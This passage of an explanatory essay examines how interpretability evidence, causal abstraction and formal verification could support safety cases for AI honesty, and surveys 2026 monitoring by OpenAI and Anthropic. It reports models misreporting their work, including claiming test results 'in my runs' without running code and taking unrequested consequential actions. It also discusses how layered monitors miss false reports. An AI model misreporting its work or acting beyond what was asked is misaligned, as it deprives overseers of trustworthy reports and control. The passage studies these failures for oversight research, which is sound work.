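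They also found a serious obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. Every simplification of a network leaves a small remainder with no obvious pattern, and a valid proof usually has to assume the worst case for each one. In the invented example, ten remainders of up to 0.8 points could add up to 8, more than the lead of 7, so the proof fails. If the remainders were independent and random in sign, they would typically add up to about 2.5, and the network would almost always be right. A sampling experiment would show this easily. The gap between what is probably true and what can be proved is likely to grow with every layer.

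Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Using their explanation of how the networks work, they could guarantee a minimum accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For 45% of the networks they trained on this group, the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95%. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, and trying to do so exposed gaps in those explanations.

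In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan come closer to what causal abstraction requires. They search for circuits in image-recognition networks and use verification software to certify that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, and that this agreement holds when the activations outside the circuit take any values in a given range. Varying those activations resembles overwriting left-out variables to measure the causal abstraction error, but the guarantee covers every value in the range instead of a sample. A high-level model would also specify what the circuit computes, which these guarantees don't.

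The proofs by Gross, Wu and their coauthors concern accuracy, not abstraction. A proof of abstraction would have to bound the share of swaps that give the predicted output, which seems feasible for networks of the same size. For a language model, size is one difficulty and the lack of exact definitions is another. A proof can refer to "the largest number in the list" because that phrase has an exact definition. Nobody has exactly defined the set of conversations in which a user asks whether a test passed, so a theorem about that set can't be stated without first replacing the set with something simpler.

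### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study a related limit in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They formalise many questions that researchers ask about circuits, such as whether a network contains a small part that reproduces its behaviour. For multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network, they analyse how the computation needed to answer each question grows with network size.

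Many of the questions are intractable: no known method always answers them in a reasonable time for large networks, and probably none exists. Several remain hard even when some feature of the network or circuit is small. Many are also hard to approximate, so accepting a nearly correct answer doesn't always help. But Adolfi and colleagues find some more modest questions that are tractable and still useful.

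These results describe the worst case. A trained network might be much easier to analyse than the worst network of its size, just as many practical scheduling problems are easy although scheduling in general is hard. DAS also avoids part of the problem by searching with gradient descent, without a guarantee of finding the best mapping. If it finds a good one, the worst-case difficulty of the search doesn't matter.

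The difficulty returns when a safety case depends on *not* finding something. The fourth premise is that no dishonest rival survives, and a failed search by a method without guarantees is weak evidence for that. Checking a description can be hard too. In 2017, Katz and coworkers showed that deciding whether a network built from ReLU units satisfies a given property on every input is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in general. Even an analyst with the right mapping could therefore be unable to prove that it works on every input.

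### Guarantees or several layers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for safety guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Their argument is strongest for very capable systems in high-stakes settings, where people can't test every situation and a single failure might be unacceptable.

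A specification for honesty might be $R = B$, which would then have the same difficulties as the first premise. A perfect certificate for the wrong variable would be worse than none if people stopped checking because of it. But advocates of guarantees can answer that we don't have to certify the model's internals. If the company makes its test software sign every log, reviewers can check the log and ignore the model's summary. Similarly, a model could supply a machine-checkable proof that its code meets a specification, so nobody would need to trust the model.

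That is a strong answer for "the test passed", and any company that can check the log directly should do so. It helps less with propositions that nobody can check easily, such as "I noticed no other security problems while I was working". Internal evidence would be most valuable for these propositions, but $B$ is also hardest to identify for them because researchers have few labelled examples.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods are on course to tell us reliably whether a very capable system is deceptive. Current tools leave part of a network unexplained, so it is hard to show that something is absent. He still thinks internal evidence is worth having as one of several layers of defence, because it can fail in different ways from other checks.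 Barez and colleagues also see promise in interpretability, but say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods miss.

Layers of oversight help less the more their failures overlap. Suppose reviewers who read transcripts miss 10% of false reports and an internal monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of false reports get past both. If the monitor misses everything the reviewers miss, 10% still get through. This could easily happen if researchers trained the monitor on the reviewers' labels, because it might have learned to predict what a reviewer would believe. A developer who relies on layers should therefore measure the overlap, for example with planted bugs that reviewers tend to overlook.

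In *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) show where such evidence might fit in a safety case. They sketch three main arguments a developer could make: that the model isn't capable of scheming, that it couldn't cause serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it tried. They also discuss evidence that the model is reasonably aligned as further support. They warn that many of the assumptions behind these arguments hadn't been confidently met and depended on open research problems.

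An abstraction result about honesty would fit best with the evidence of alignment. It could also support the argument from safeguards, if a monitor reads $B$ and raises an alarm when the model's report doesn't match it. The two uses depend on the six premises to very different degrees. A safeguard can be useful even if $B$ only roughly correlates with the truth, as long as it catches some false reports that would otherwise be missed. But if the company stops checking the model's work because it believes the model is honest, an error in the first premise could make every later report unreliable.

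### What developers rely on in 2026

OpenAI uses internal evidence mainly as a safeguard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's activations at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems, such as unauthorised access or data theft, to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Classifiers like these are probes, so by themselves they provide only correlational evidence, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. This is adequate for a first screen, because a false alarm only triggers an investigation and other layers may catch what the screen misses.

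OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out a broader approach. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge the difficulty of making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It also says that OpenAI relies heavily on security and sandboxing (running models in isolated environments) during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The safety argument during research is therefore meant to hold even if the model is dishonest, but it depends more on alignment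 once a model has wider access.

In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing what the model represented internally, because repeated false reports are a good enough reason to withhold a model, whether they are lies or mistakes. Trusting a model's reports requires much more evidence, and an abstraction result might provide some of it.

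Anthropic's argument is closer in form to the six premises. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026), Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and refers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. The report divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Part of the third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. Evidence from inside the models probably has the most effect here. The fourth claim concerns misalignment that appears only in some contexts, as the conditional liar's does. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

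The Mythos 5.1 system card gives an example of internal evidence. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some transcripts as concerning, and a Claude-based investigator searched them for places where the model's internal states differed from what it said. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

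One finding closely resembles the coding example. The model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game in a chat where it could not run code, yet its testing notes described one version as winning decisively "in my runs". According to the autoencoder's descriptions at those words, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment. In another pattern, the model did something consequential that the user hadn't requested, while its internal state represented the user as having approved it. If both readings are right, the first is a case of $R \neq B$ and the second is a case where $B$ itself is wrong, so they need different remedies.

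These readings are useful leads, but they come from transcripts selected because something looked wrong, so they don't show how often such problems occur. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version Anthropic released, so the sixth premise remains open. Anthropic found similar issues in earlier models and didn't regard these as signs of significant misalignment.

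*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they were evaluating, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to a Claude-based investigator. The human review helps, but the reviewers saw patterns that Claude had already found and sorted.

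Neither company presents this evidence as a formal causal abstraction. The autoencoder readings lack a high-level model of how the report depends on the internal state, a mapping from activations to that model's variables, and a measure of how often swapping internal states produces the predicted report. To supply these for the browser game, researchers would need comparable sessions in which the AI model did run the simulation. They could then copy the state for "never ran it" into those sessions and see whether the AI model stops claiming a result in its testing notes.
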